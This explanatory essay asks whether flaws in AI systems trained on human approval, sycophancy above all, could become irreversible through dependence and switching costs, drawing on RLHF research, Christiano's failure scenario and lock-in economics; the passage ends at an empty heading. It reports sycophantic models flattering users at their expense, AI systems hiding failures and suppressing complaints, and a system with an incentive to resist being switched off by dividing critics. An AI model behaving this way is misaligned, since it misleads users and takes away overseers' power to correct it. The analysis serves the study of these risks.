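# Dependence and switching costs as a route to irreversible failures of AI systems trained for approval

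## Systems trained for approval and the claim that their errors could outlast discovery

Approval training means training an AI model to produce outputs that people, or models imitating people, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn a text-predicting language model into ChatGPT. People sometimes give high ratings to outputs that don't serve their interests, so a model can learn to please its users at their expense.

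Some researchers have argued that an error of this kind could outlast its discovery. By the time people understood what was wrong, users, firms and governments might rely on the flawed systems so heavily that no one would be willing to accept the losses from correcting them. This argument differs from the more familiar worry that an AI system would resist being changed or switched off, because it applies even if the system is entirely passive.

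### How approval training works

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. After its initial training, a language model only continues text, so developers first train it on example questions with good answers until it responds as an assistant would. People then compare two or more answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score estimating how much people would like it. In the last step, the assistant generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

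A little mathematics shows why small biases in the ratings matter. In the usual version, developers assume that the probability of a person preferring answer y to answer y′ on prompt x is

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where r is the reward score and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then seeks the highest average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the exact solution to that problem, in which the trained model gives answer y with probability proportional to

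π(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)).

Here π is the probability before this stage of training, and β measures how strongly the training pushes towards reward. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. Before training, it agrees 20% of the time. If agreeing scores one point higher, the formula gives an agreement rate of about 40% at β = 1 and about 83% at β = 3. A small difference in ratings can therefore make agreement the model's usual response, without requiring the model to intend anything.

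The bias toward sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) comes from human raters, who may prefer a reply that feels supportive or may share the user's mistake. To measure how often reward models learn this bias, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large batches, sycophancy rose on those prompts, while replies became more truthful on the prompts where the reward favoured correction. Approval training therefore strengthens whatever the reward already favours, which is not always flattery.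 Because the test questions contained planted errors, the 30 to 40% figure is not an estimate of how often assistants flatter people in ordinary use.

A rating is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the user's real benefit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes human feedback as a noisy, partial observation of what people value. Lambert notes that raters work in a controlled setting and may not want what later users want. He connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. With enough optimisation, the reward score keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then declines. Lambert considers this unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned approximation, though developers have several ways to limit it.

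Someone in a strained relationship might ask an AI assistant what to text back, like the polished message and send it, then later regret it because it did not express what they felt. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found cases like this in an automated, privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Some users who had sent AI-drafted messages came back and wrote "it wasn't me". Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

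The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. This is what one would expect if users were approving of conversations that did not benefit them, although Sharma and colleagues note that it may also reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else's judgement. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

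Developers no longer train only for approval. They also train on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and on data generated from written principles. Human feedback still has a central role, according to Sharma and colleagues.

### From a bad proxy to a loss of control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier helped to develop training from human preferences, described how a gap between what is measured and what people want might grow into a problem that a whole society could not undo. Part I, "You get what you measure", assumes only that people cannot specify what they really want, and so give AI systems goals that are easy to measure. Part II concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

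The argument starts from the limits of trial and error. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is harder to use for helping Bob decide whether a vote for Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning widens this difference because it can try enormous numbers of strategies when the results can be scored, but is much less help otherwise.

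Institutions then use such systems to optimise proxies for their goals and give them growing influence. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security. As the systems keep optimising these figures, the figures stop reflecting actual safety, and the systems end up hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano sketches the same pattern for companies pursuing profit, for investors, and for legislation designed to appear to address real problems.

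For a while, people keep up by noticing failures, improving the proxies and prohibiting the worst abuses. But as the arrangement grows more complex, correcting it becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people hand that job as well to systems trained by trial and error, which pursue measurable targets of their own. Meanwhile, any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Most people are still getting richer, and informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone badly wrong. Human influence over the direction of society weakens until it can no longer change much.

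Approval training fits this account closely. In the discussion under the essay, Christiano considers systems trained to take actions that lead to videos people would rate as acceptable. He thinks this training would probably stop the systems from killing anyone, but that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the trouble would lie in facts too complicated for the raters to judge.

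Part I is a scenario without a supporting model or data, and Christiano did not consider it the most likely future. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Several readers doubted even the conditional story. Tobias Baumann pointed out that human organisations already pursue what they can measure, and asked why AI should make this worse. Christiano answered that current machine learning consists largely of trying things and doing more of what works, but conceded that advanced AI need not have this limitation. Rohin Shah expected the problem to be solved by default, since better AI could also improve human reasoning.

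Carl Shulman objected that the middle of the story is unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and reverse the earlier damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would soon lose nearly everything. The first case assumes that those who can undo a harmful use of AI will do so. That is plausible where undoing it is easy, but much less obvious where their hospitals, tax offices or export industries run on the system.

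### Five ways a society could get stuck

The essay leaves it rather unclear why people could not take back control before it was too late. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, tried to fill that gap with five mechanisms, offered as a best guess after about 70 hours of work:

1. **Short-term incentives:** a firm or government that gives up a flawed but useful system loses ground to rivals that keep it, so each one keeps it even if all would gain by stopping together.
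2. **Regulatory capture:** people who profit from the systems lobby and donate to block rules against them.
3. **Genuine ambiguity:** life improves by many clear measures, so people disagree in good faith about whether there is a problem.
4. **Dependency and deskilling:** institutions come to need the systems in order to function, and people stop learning the skills that would replace them.
5. **Opposition:** attempts to take back influence fail, either because the systems' good figures conceal the need for them or because the systems act against them.

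Short-term incentives, regulatory capture, genuine ambiguity and dependency do not require an AI system that resists correction. They would apply equally to a spreadsheet that enough people relied on. Opposition may or may not involve such resistance. If reported safety and satisfaction look excellent because the systems optimise those measures, people may see no reason to intervene, even though no system has resisted them. Clarke also describes a stronger form of opposition, in which a system has an incentive to prevent people from switching it off because that would lower its score. What it could do to prevent this would depend on how general its abilities were. A narrow police system that minimises complaints before the end of each day might offer better protection to people who do not complain, whereas a more general one could try to divide its critics or cut off research into alternatives.

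Entrenchment occurs when an AI system becomes harder to correct because people rely on it, without any effort by the system to prevent correction. Strategic resistance is action by an AI system aimed at preventing its own correction or removal. A flattering assistant whose users protest when the developer tries to make it more candid is entrenched. The flattery helps keep the assistant in place, but training selected it because it earned good ratings, and the assistant is not acting to prevent its own retraining. The distinction matters because Clarke's argument that a delay could become permanent relies on both dependency and opposition. If the system does not resist, the remaining obstacles are dependency and good figures that conceal the error, and the concealment matters much less once people have recognised the error.

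### Unrecognised, costly and permanent errors

Discussions of lock-in often merge three conditions that call for different responses: an error may be unrecognised, recognised but hard to correct, or permanent. Take the police system that lowers complaints by discouraging people from making them. As long as commanders trust the falling numbers, the error is unrecognised, and an independent survey of victims could reveal it. If the force has already dismissed its complaints staff by the time a survey exposes the problem, further surveys will not help much, because correcting the error now takes money, trained people and time. The error would be permanent only if no one could assemble enough of these to undo it.

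Genuine ambiguity mainly helps to keep an error unrecognised, or recognised by too few people. Short-term incentives, regulatory capture and dependency can make the error persist even after everyone knows about it. An error that persists for these reasons is not necessarily permanent, and permanence needs a separate test.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call a change in society practically irreversible when no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. This standard is demanding because it depends on what the most determined group could achieve, regardless of what the majority would choose. If a ministry keeps a faulty system for twenty years because a replacement would consume a tenth of its budget, the change is not practically irreversible, since the ministry could have paid for the replacement.

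Lock-in is a weaker condition, in which an option persists because leaving it costs more than those who could leave expect to gain. A cheaper alternative or a worse scandal can therefore end it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also use the word without implying that the option is bad.

Their definition does allow some room for cost. It builds on earlier work by Verbruggen, who counts a change as irreversible if revoking it is impossible "or extremely costly". Their own example is electricity. Eliminating it now would very probably cause catastrophic loss of life as healthcare and international trade broke down. When the consequences are that severe, there is little difference between a change people cannot reverse and one they could never accept reversing. A financial cost of millions, or even billions, is far less severe.

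Suppose the people in charge have identified an error, agree that it is one, and face an AI system that does nothing to resist them. The obstacles that could still prevent correction depend on whether they attempt exit or repair in place. Exit means they stop using AI systems for a task and do it another way. Repair in place means they retrain or replace the model while the organisation still relies on AI for the task.

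Clarke's discussion of dependency considers what would happen if research showed that using electricity would make the long-run future worse. Clarke expects that people would study how to modify the network and try to discredit the research, but hardly anyone would give up electricity. Dependence on that scale rules out abandoning a technology, but people can still modify it, and the need to do so becomes more urgent.

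A hospital that can no longer draw up its staff rota by hand would have to retrain people and accept months of disruption to stop using AI, but its supplier might deliver a corrected model as a software update. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for sycophancy that subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward on prompts containing a false belief and leaves the rest of training unchanged. The penalty requires reliably detecting agreement, which is hard when the user only implies a belief.

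Repairing a model in place can also fail. The supplier may not find the repair profitable, users may prefer the old behaviour, and other software may depend on the model's quirks. A replacement trained on the same kind of ratings may also have the same fault, and the organisation would then have paid to switch without fixing it.

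## Models of lock-in and of the decision to switch

In the 1980s economists began modeling why people keep a product or method when a better one exists. Some of these models explain how a worse option comes to dominate. Others identify when a person or firm already using the worse option would gain by switching. Both kinds are relevant to an AI system whose flaws people know about and tolerate.

The models share the idea of path dependence, which is that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates this with railway track. More than half of the world's railways use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because George Stephenson, who built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, had worked with that width on a coal tramway near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge, but wheels have to fit the track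 and a new line benefits from connecting with its neighbours, so one railway after another copied Stephenson's choice.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave lock-in its best-known mathematical form. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Neither side is better, but once somewhat more people happen to drive on the left, it becomes safer to join them, and eventually everyone does. Driving on the left has increasing returns, meaning it becomes more attractive as more people do it.

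The model, which reached a wide audience through Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of adopter. One type naturally prefers A and the other prefers B. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once and keeps that choice. The payoff from a technology is a fixed preference plus r times the number of people who have already adopted it. An adopter therefore compares

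a + r·n(A) with b + r·n(B),

where a and b are the adopter's own preferences for the two technologies, and n(A) and n(B) count the earlier adopters of each.

An adopter who prefers B will still choose A if A's lead, n(A) − n(B), is greater than (b − a)/r. If the preference for B, b − a, is worth 2 and r is 0.1, the critical lead is 20. Once 80 people have adopted A and fewer than 60 have adopted B, for example, both types of adopter choose A. Each new adopter then adds to A's lead, and nothing in the model can reverse it. B wins in the same way if its lead exceeds 20.

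Until one technology gets that far ahead, each new adopter is equally likely to move the lead one step towards A or one step towards B. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which are points from which the walk cannot return. The walk always reaches one of them eventually, because a run of luck will carry the lead that far if adopters keep arriving. With the numbers above and a level start, each technology has an even chance of winning, and the contest lasts a little over 400 adopters on average. An early lead of ten for A, which may come only from the order of arrival, raises its chance to about three in four.

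In that example neither technology is better for everybody. To show that the winner could be worse, Arthur used a second example in which all adopters are alike and the technologies improve at different rates:

| Earlier adopters of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 31 |

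The first adopter can get a payoff of 10 from option A or 4 from option B, and chooses A. The second faces the same choice with A slightly improved. Everyone chooses A because it gives each of them the higher payoff at the time, so B never gets the adopters it needs to improve. If the payoffs rise after every ten adopters, the first hundred people receive 1,450 in total, when they could have received 1,750 if they had all chosen B.

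Correction also becomes more expensive with time. At the start, a subsidy of just over 6 would be enough to get someone to try B. After 90 people have chosen A, it would take just over 15. Arthur concluded that small subsidies have no effect once a market has locked in, but that a large enough subsidy could move the whole market to the other option.

These results depend on returns that keep increasing. Arthur showed that if popularity makes a technology less attractive, for example by driving up the price of its materials, two competing technologies end up sharing the market. They can also share it if the gains from experience level off for both. Whether AI systems meet this condition is an empirical question. An assistant may become more useful as other people build software around it or learn to work with its output, but that benefit could stop growing long before everyone has adopted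 it.

Arthur's model also has a limit that matters more for correcting known errors, which is that nobody in it ever switches. It explains why newcomers keep joining the leading technology, but it doesn't include switching costs. Arthur thought that most real cases differed from his formal ones. In his view, people usually adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and when those conditions change, users and the surrounding machinery have already adapted to it.

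### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The typewriter keyboard became the standard real-world example of lock-in. In the 1870s Christopher Sholes arranged the keys so that his machine's type bars would jam less often, and machines with that problem soon went out of use. The economic historian Paul David (1985) explained in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* why the layout outlasted those machines. As Puffert recounts the argument, typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire people trained on them, which gave later typists a reason to learn the same layout. Hardly anyone adopted the rival keyboard that August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s, although it was supposedly so much faster that typists would recover the cost of retraining ten days after they started.

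Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The most impressive figures for the Dvorak layout came from a wartime US Navy study in which its inventor, August Dvorak, was involved. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, an account of the layout, accepts that the Navy experiments were biased at best and fabricated at worst. In the mid-1950s Earle Strong ran a properly controlled test for the US General Services Administration, and the results did not support Dvorak's claims. Liebowitz and Margolis also cited ergonomic studies that put the layout's advantage over QWERTY at 2 to 6% at most. Donald Norman, a specialist in ergonomics, later estimated it at about 10%.

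Puffert concludes that history probably left typists with a somewhat slower keyboard, but that Liebowitz and Margolis were right that retraining would not have been worth the cost. They were less successful in explaining how QWERTY won. They suggested that manufacturers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but did not show that any did so while QWERTY was becoming the standard.

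The history of the video recorder shows that a better product can overcome an early lead when buyers notice the difference and care about it. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American home market for nearly two years. VHS machines, which could record for longer, went on sale there in 1977 and outsold Betamax within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Other researchers have found that increasing returns also played a part, because manufacturers and distributors backed VHS when they saw others doing so.

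### When a bad outcome counts as inefficient

Liebowitz and Margolis also objected on theoretical grounds. In Arthur's second example, someone who knew that B would eventually be better could buy the rights to it and pay people to start using it. Paying each of the first ten adopters a little over 6, and each of the next ten a little over 3, would cost about 90. Across a hundred adopters, B would then create 300 more in value than A, and the owner could recover the subsidy from later customers. So a market ends up with the worse technology only if no one sees this opportunity or no one can profit from it. Arthur had excluded this opportunity by assuming that nobody owned either technology. He also found that foresight does not always help, because adopters who expect one technology to win may adopt it sooner.

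Unlike railway track widths, AI models have owners, so the objection applies more strongly to them. A developer with a more candid assistant could sell it below cost until enough customers had switched. But it would recover the loss only if customers were willing to pay for candour, and they do not always rate candid answers more highly.

To make clear what kinds of path dependence they were disputing, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), distinguished three degrees:

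1. **First-degree:** an earlier choice shapes later ones, but nobody loses by it. Someone who parts their hair on the left as a child may do so for life.
2. **Second-degree:** a choice turns out worse than an alternative, but no one could have known this at the time. People may regret the choice and still find it too costly to change.
3. **Third-degree:** people knew of a better outcome and could have achieved it at a cost below the benefit, but did not. This includes a chance that they missed in the past and one that they are passing up now.

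Margolis and Liebowitz count only third-degree path dependence as an inefficiency, and they knew of no convincing example in a market. They limited that finding to private markets and noted that less is known about other settings (Margolis and Liebowitz 1998). This is a large exception here because the question includes governments, whose decisions can reinforce themselves in ways that have no market equivalent.

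In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, a recognised but uncorrected AI error could be second-degree or third-degree. It would be second-degree, an unfortunate result of reasonable decisions, if nobody could have foreseen it when an organisation adopted the system and correcting it now would cost more than the harm it does. It would be third-degree if the organisation had known about it at the time and had an affordable alternative, or if correction were worth its full cost today and still did not happen. Classifying a recognised error therefore also requires knowing what correction would cost. Christiano described the danger of optimising measurable targets in 2019, but a general warning like this is not enough to classify a later error, because people can anticipate a danger without having a better method they could afford to use.

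Liebowitz and Margolis also count the cost of getting everyone to agree as a cost like any other, so an arrangement can look efficient merely because the people it harms would find it expensive to organise. Puffert discusses a case that tests this view. British railways carried coal in small, badly braked wagons long after larger ones had become practical, and the economist Thorstein Veblen ridiculed the small wagons as early as 1915. The historian Peter Scott later estimated that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. Another historian defended the small wagons because they suited customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from them in this way.

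Collieries and other private owners held many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry these wagons at set rates or to pay their owners substantial compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Replacing them was therefore a poor investment for the railways, although an excellent one for the country. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised coal and the railways following the Second World War, but the replacement was then quick. Changing the ownership rules removed most of the cost that had made keeping the old wagons seem rational.

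Whether this was third-degree path dependence depends on whether changing the ownership was worth the cost, which Scott did not examine. For an AI error, the size of the loss may matter more than this classification, because a second-degree error can still do enormous harm. Judging by the coal wagon case, anyone who finds an error too expensive to correct should check which laws and contracts make it so.

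### Sunk costs and switching costs

A switching cost is everything lost or spent in moving from one system to another, beyond the price of the new one. People can still avoid it by staying. They often give the money they have already spent on a system as a reason not to leave, but that money is a sunk cost and should not affect the decision, because they cannot recover it whether they stay or leave. A hospital that has paid 3 million for an AI system that draws up staff rotas should ignore that sum when deciding whether to change systems, but should count the weeks of retraining and the operations cancelled during the changeover.

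Past spending can still matter indirectly, because it leaves behind something that works. Suppose the old system costs 6 a year to run, while a better one would cost 4 a year to run plus 3 a year to cover its purchase. The organisation should keep the old system, since 6 is less than 7. Liebowitz and Margolis treat this as an ordinary business decision, and the delay lasts only as long as the old equipment. When the old system wears out, replacing it with the same kind would also add 3 a year, bringing its cost to 9, so the organisation should switch to the better system at 7.

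If long-lived equipment were the only obstacle, AI errors would be unusually easy to correct, since developers replace models far more often than railways replace wagons. But David's account of path dependence includes two conditions that can outlast any piece of equipment. The first is that the parts of a system may have to fit each other, as wheels fit track, so that no one can replace them one at a time. The second is that people's skills are a durable investment. The railway gauge of the 1830s is still in use, although none of the rolling stock is, because railways never renew all their track and trains at once. An organisation could replace its AI model every year while its staff, contracts and other software continued to depend on having a model of the same kind.

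### Why organisations wait before leaving

Hysteresis is the persistence of a choice after the conditions that justified it have gone. Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) shows how it arises when a firm must pay once to start an activity and again to stop it.

Suppose leaving an AI system would cost an organisation 40, and the organisation discounts future money at 10% a year. Losing 4 a year forever is then equivalent to losing 4/0.10 = 40 today. If the system causes a loss of less than 4 a year, staying is cheaper than leaving, even when everyone knows exactly how large the loss will be.

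Adoption also has a threshold. If adopting the system costs 60, it makes sense only when the expected gain is more than 6 a year. When the expected result is between a gain of 6 and a loss of 4 a year, an organisation should keep doing what it did before. For example, two identical hospitals might differ only in that one had the chance to adopt the system when it was expected to gain 7 a year. If conditions then worsen and the system loses 3 a year, it is sensible for the hospital that adopted it to keep it and for the other to stay out.

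Uncertainty widens this range. Suppose the system is losing 5 a year. If the loss were certain to continue, it would cost 50 in today's money, and paying 40 to leave would be better. But suppose the supplier is working on a repair, and in a year the organisation will learn whether the loss has fallen to zero or doubled to 10, with equal probability. If it waits, it loses 5 in the first year and then has a 50% chance of having to pay 40 to leave. The expected cost is (5 + 20)/1.10, or about 23 in today's money, much less than 40. Under these assumptions, the first-year loss would have to reach 24 before leaving at once became the better choice. The example is extreme because all the uncertainty disappears after one year, but in general, waiting to find out more has value when leaving is expensive to undo and the future is unclear.

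The same reasoning favours caution before adoption. Two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should give extra weight to options that can still be changed. Economists call this extra weight option value, and it applies even if the decision-maker does not dislike risk.

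For example, a tax office might consider dismissing the staff who check returns by hand and relying entirely on an AI system. There is an 80% chance that the system is sound, in which case the office gains 30. Otherwise, it loses 60 and cannot get its staff back. The expected gain is 24 − 12 = 12, so immediate adoption looks worthwhile. But if a one-year trial costs 5 and reveals whether the system is sound, the office can adopt it only in the good case. The expected gain is then 24 − 5 = 19. The office would overlook this better option if it compared only immediate adoption with no adoption.

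Option value therefore favours delay both before an organisation comes to rely on a system and before it leaves one. Whether it is wise to delay leaving depends on what happens to the cost of leaving in the meantime. In the example above, that cost stayed at 40 while the organisation waited for news. If waiting lets skills disappear and more work come to depend on the system, the cost rises, and the organisation may no longer be able to afford to leave by the time it has better information.

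### How long correction remains worthwhile

A simple model shows what growing reliance could do to the decision. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real system. Suppose an error causes harm worth h every year for as long as it remains, and future harm is discounted at a rate r, which here has nothing to do with Arthur's r. Correction removes harm with a present value of h/r. It costs S₀ today, and this cost grows at a rate g as people come to rely on the system. Correction after t years is worthwhile as long as

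h/r > S₀ · e^(gt).

Solving for t gives the last date on which correction pays:

T = ln(h/(r·S₀)) / g.

If the yearly harm is 10, the discount rate is 5%, and the switching cost starts at 50 and grows continuously at 30% a year, then avoiding the harm is worth 10/0.05 = 200, four times the initial switching cost. The switching cost reaches 200 at T = ln(4)/0.3, or about 4.6 years.

The organisation that pays for correction may not bear all the harm. If it bears only 30%, correction is worth 60 to it rather than 200, and the last date for correction comes after about seven months.

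| Years of delay | Switching cost | Net gain to everyone | Net gain to an organisation bearing 30% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 150 | 10 |
| 1 | 67 | 133 | −7 |
| 2 | 91 | 109 | −31 |
| 4 | 166 | 34 | −106 |
| 5 | 224 | −24 | −164 |

For about four years, correction would benefit society as a whole but not the organisation that has to carry it out. After two years, the organisation would lose 31 by correcting the error, while everyone else would gain 140. As Liebowitz and Margolis would point out, the others could pay it to act and still be much better off. If arranging the payment cost the victims less than the remaining 109, or if a court could make the organisation liable, leaving the error in place would be third-degree path dependence. If the victims are scattered and unidentified, they may never make the payment. Rivalry between developers could also shorten the time available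 for correction, if a developer that corrected an error alone would lose customers.

Halving the growth rate g to 15% doubles the available time to about 9.2 years, whereas doubling the harm adds only 2.3 years. Slowing the growth of reliance may therefore do more to keep correction practical than proving that the error is twice as serious.

A fully informed decision-maker who bears all the harm also has no reason to delay correcting the error, because the switching cost grows faster than the discount rate. In this model, an error persists until correction is no longer worthwhile only if people discover it late, disagree about it, or leave the decision to someone who bears too little of the harm.

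The result depends heavily on the assumption that harm stays constant while the switching cost grows. Both may grow for the same reason, since a system with more users can mislead more people. Suppose harm grows at a rate k, and the decision-maker values it at each date as if it would stay at its current level. The last date at which correction is worthwhile is then ln(h/(r·S₀))/(g − k). If harm grows by 20% a year, the time available rises from 4.6 years to almost 14. If harm grows as fast as the switching cost, the benefit of correction remains four times the cost, and correction is always worthwhile.

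The switching cost could also stop growing once most of the work that AI can do depends on AI. If it levelled off at 150 in the original example, it would never reach the 200 that correction is worth. It might fall if engineers built better tools for moving work between systems. Growing reliance also raises the switching cost much more directly than the cost of repairing the existing system. Correction stops being worthwhile only if the cost of the cheapest effective correction grows faster than the harm for long enough.

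### Late discovery and declining judgement

David Collingridge (1980), in *The Social Control of Technology*, described the problem of timing more generally, in what is now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is part of so much else that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge thought better forecasting was unlikely to solve the problem, so he favoured technologies and decisions that people can correct cheaply.

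In the timing model, the dilemma depends on whether people recognise the harm before the last date on which correction is worthwhile. If they recognise it after three years, the organisation that bears all the harm still has more than a year and a half to act, while the one that bears 30% is more than two years too late. Earlier audits would help people recognise the harm sooner, and keeping trained staff or limiting the first deployment would give them longer to act. The dilemma is only a tendency, however. North American railways built track in six widely used gauges but agreed on a common standard soon after long-distance traffic made the differences costly.

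AI systems may make recognition itself more difficult if people who rely on them become worse at judging their output. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adds this possibility to Arthur's model. The payoff from delegating work to AI, when n people do so, is

U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they require, and r again measures the benefit of doing what others do. In Arthur's model a technology only gets better with use. Hila assumes that quality falls as delegation spreads, because undetected errors accumulate and people lose the ability to evaluate the results.

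Delegation can still remain attractive while quality falls. The payoff keeps rising as long as r exceeds the loss of quality per new adopter divided by C. If C is 10 and r is 0.1, each new adopter can lower quality by almost 1 point without making delegation less rewarding. Hila compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone checked the results. Careful users take longer, fall behind colleagues who accept whatever the system produces, and eventually stop checking too. Hila also argues that when users cannot easily tell whether a system is trustworthy, competition may reward developers for making it seem so, including through sycophancy.

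If this is right, the timing model's assumptions are too optimistic, because the same loss of skill would delay the discovery of errors and make it harder to work without the system.

Hila's paper is theoretical and contains no data. It does not estimate how fast quality declines or how much people gain from delegating when others do. In its formula, quality falls from the start, although Hila writes that quality may improve at first and deteriorate only when adoption passes a threshold. The formula also uses the actual quality of the results, but people who cannot detect errors will act on the quality they perceive. Separating actual and perceived quality would probably strengthen the argument, since people will not stop delegating because of errors they do not notice.

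Hila does not consider this outcome inevitable. A persistent minority who check results because they want to understand them could prevent everyone else from drifting into uncritical use. Organisations could also require people to show where a result came from and penalise those who don't check it, which would make careful work less of a disadvantage. Even without such rules, Hila expects widespread delegation to become unstable if errors multiply until nobody can tell good work from bad.

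## Users who want the flawed system back

Railway gauges and the QWERTY keyboard were hard to replace because of what people had built or learned around them, not because people were fond of them. Approval training can add attachment as a further obstacle, because flattery that earns high ratings becomes part of what people like about the system. A developer that corrects the flattery also takes away something users enjoy, and some of them will want it back.

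User demand for a flawed system can keep an error in place only if several steps happen in turn. People have to prefer the faulty answers, trust the system more because of them and keep coming back. They then have to form a habit or attachment strong enough to make them resist a correction, and the developer has to give way. Experiments have tested the early steps, but the main evidence for the later ones comes from records of real conversations and from the protests over GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT twice.

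### Flattery, trust and the intention to return

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied what happens when people ask an AI model about a conflict with someone else. They first tested how often 11 models took the user's side. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases on average. When one writer had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins, GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable", according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

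The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read a post about a dispute, imagined they had written it, and read an AI response that either approved of the writer's behaviour or agreed with the human verdict that it was wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed either to approve or to disapprove of the participant's behaviour.

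Afterwards, participants rated themselves and the model, mostly on seven-point scales. The table shows the difference in average rating between people who received approval and those who did not.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
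| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morality | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

People therefore preferred the model that left them less willing to repair a relationship. The effect on reuse was modest, about 0.8 of a point on the seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.6 in the second. It does not mean that 13% more people would have returned.

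The preference is also hard to interpret because, in the second experiment, the researchers told the disapproving model to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the participant had done. Some participants may have preferred the flattering model only because they disliked being condemned, and might have been just as happy with a balanced one. The first experiment is a better test of flattery against candour, because the critical response matched what human readers had concluded, but its participants were judging advice about somebody else's dispute.

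Participants learned only after the survey that the researchers had set the model to approve or disapprove. Those who received approval described the model as fair and objective about as often as those who received criticism. The experiments therefore show that people like flattery they have not recognised as flattery. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might stop liking it once they recognised it, as they would with an insincere friend, but they did not test this. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an enlarged version of the paper in *Science* under the same title, covering three experiments with 2,405 participants. The Decoder reported that telling people an AI had written the response did not weaken the effect, but that is different from telling them the response was flattering.

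The experiments also measured intentions after a single session, so they cannot show whether people become dependent. A small difference in return rates could have a large effect if it lasted. Suppose, using invented rates, that 80% of a candid assistant's users come back each week, compared with 85% for a flattering one. After ten weeks, the candid assistant would have kept about 11% of its original users and the flattering one about 20%. If the flattering assistant's return rate fell to 80% after four weeks, it would have kept only about 14%. No one has published an experiment of this kind that followed users for long enough to show whether such an advantage lasts.

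Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy because it brings users back, but developers have other reasons to act, including their reputations. When the *Science* version appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to the Associated Press story in ScienceAlert, *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

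### Approval and regret in real conversations

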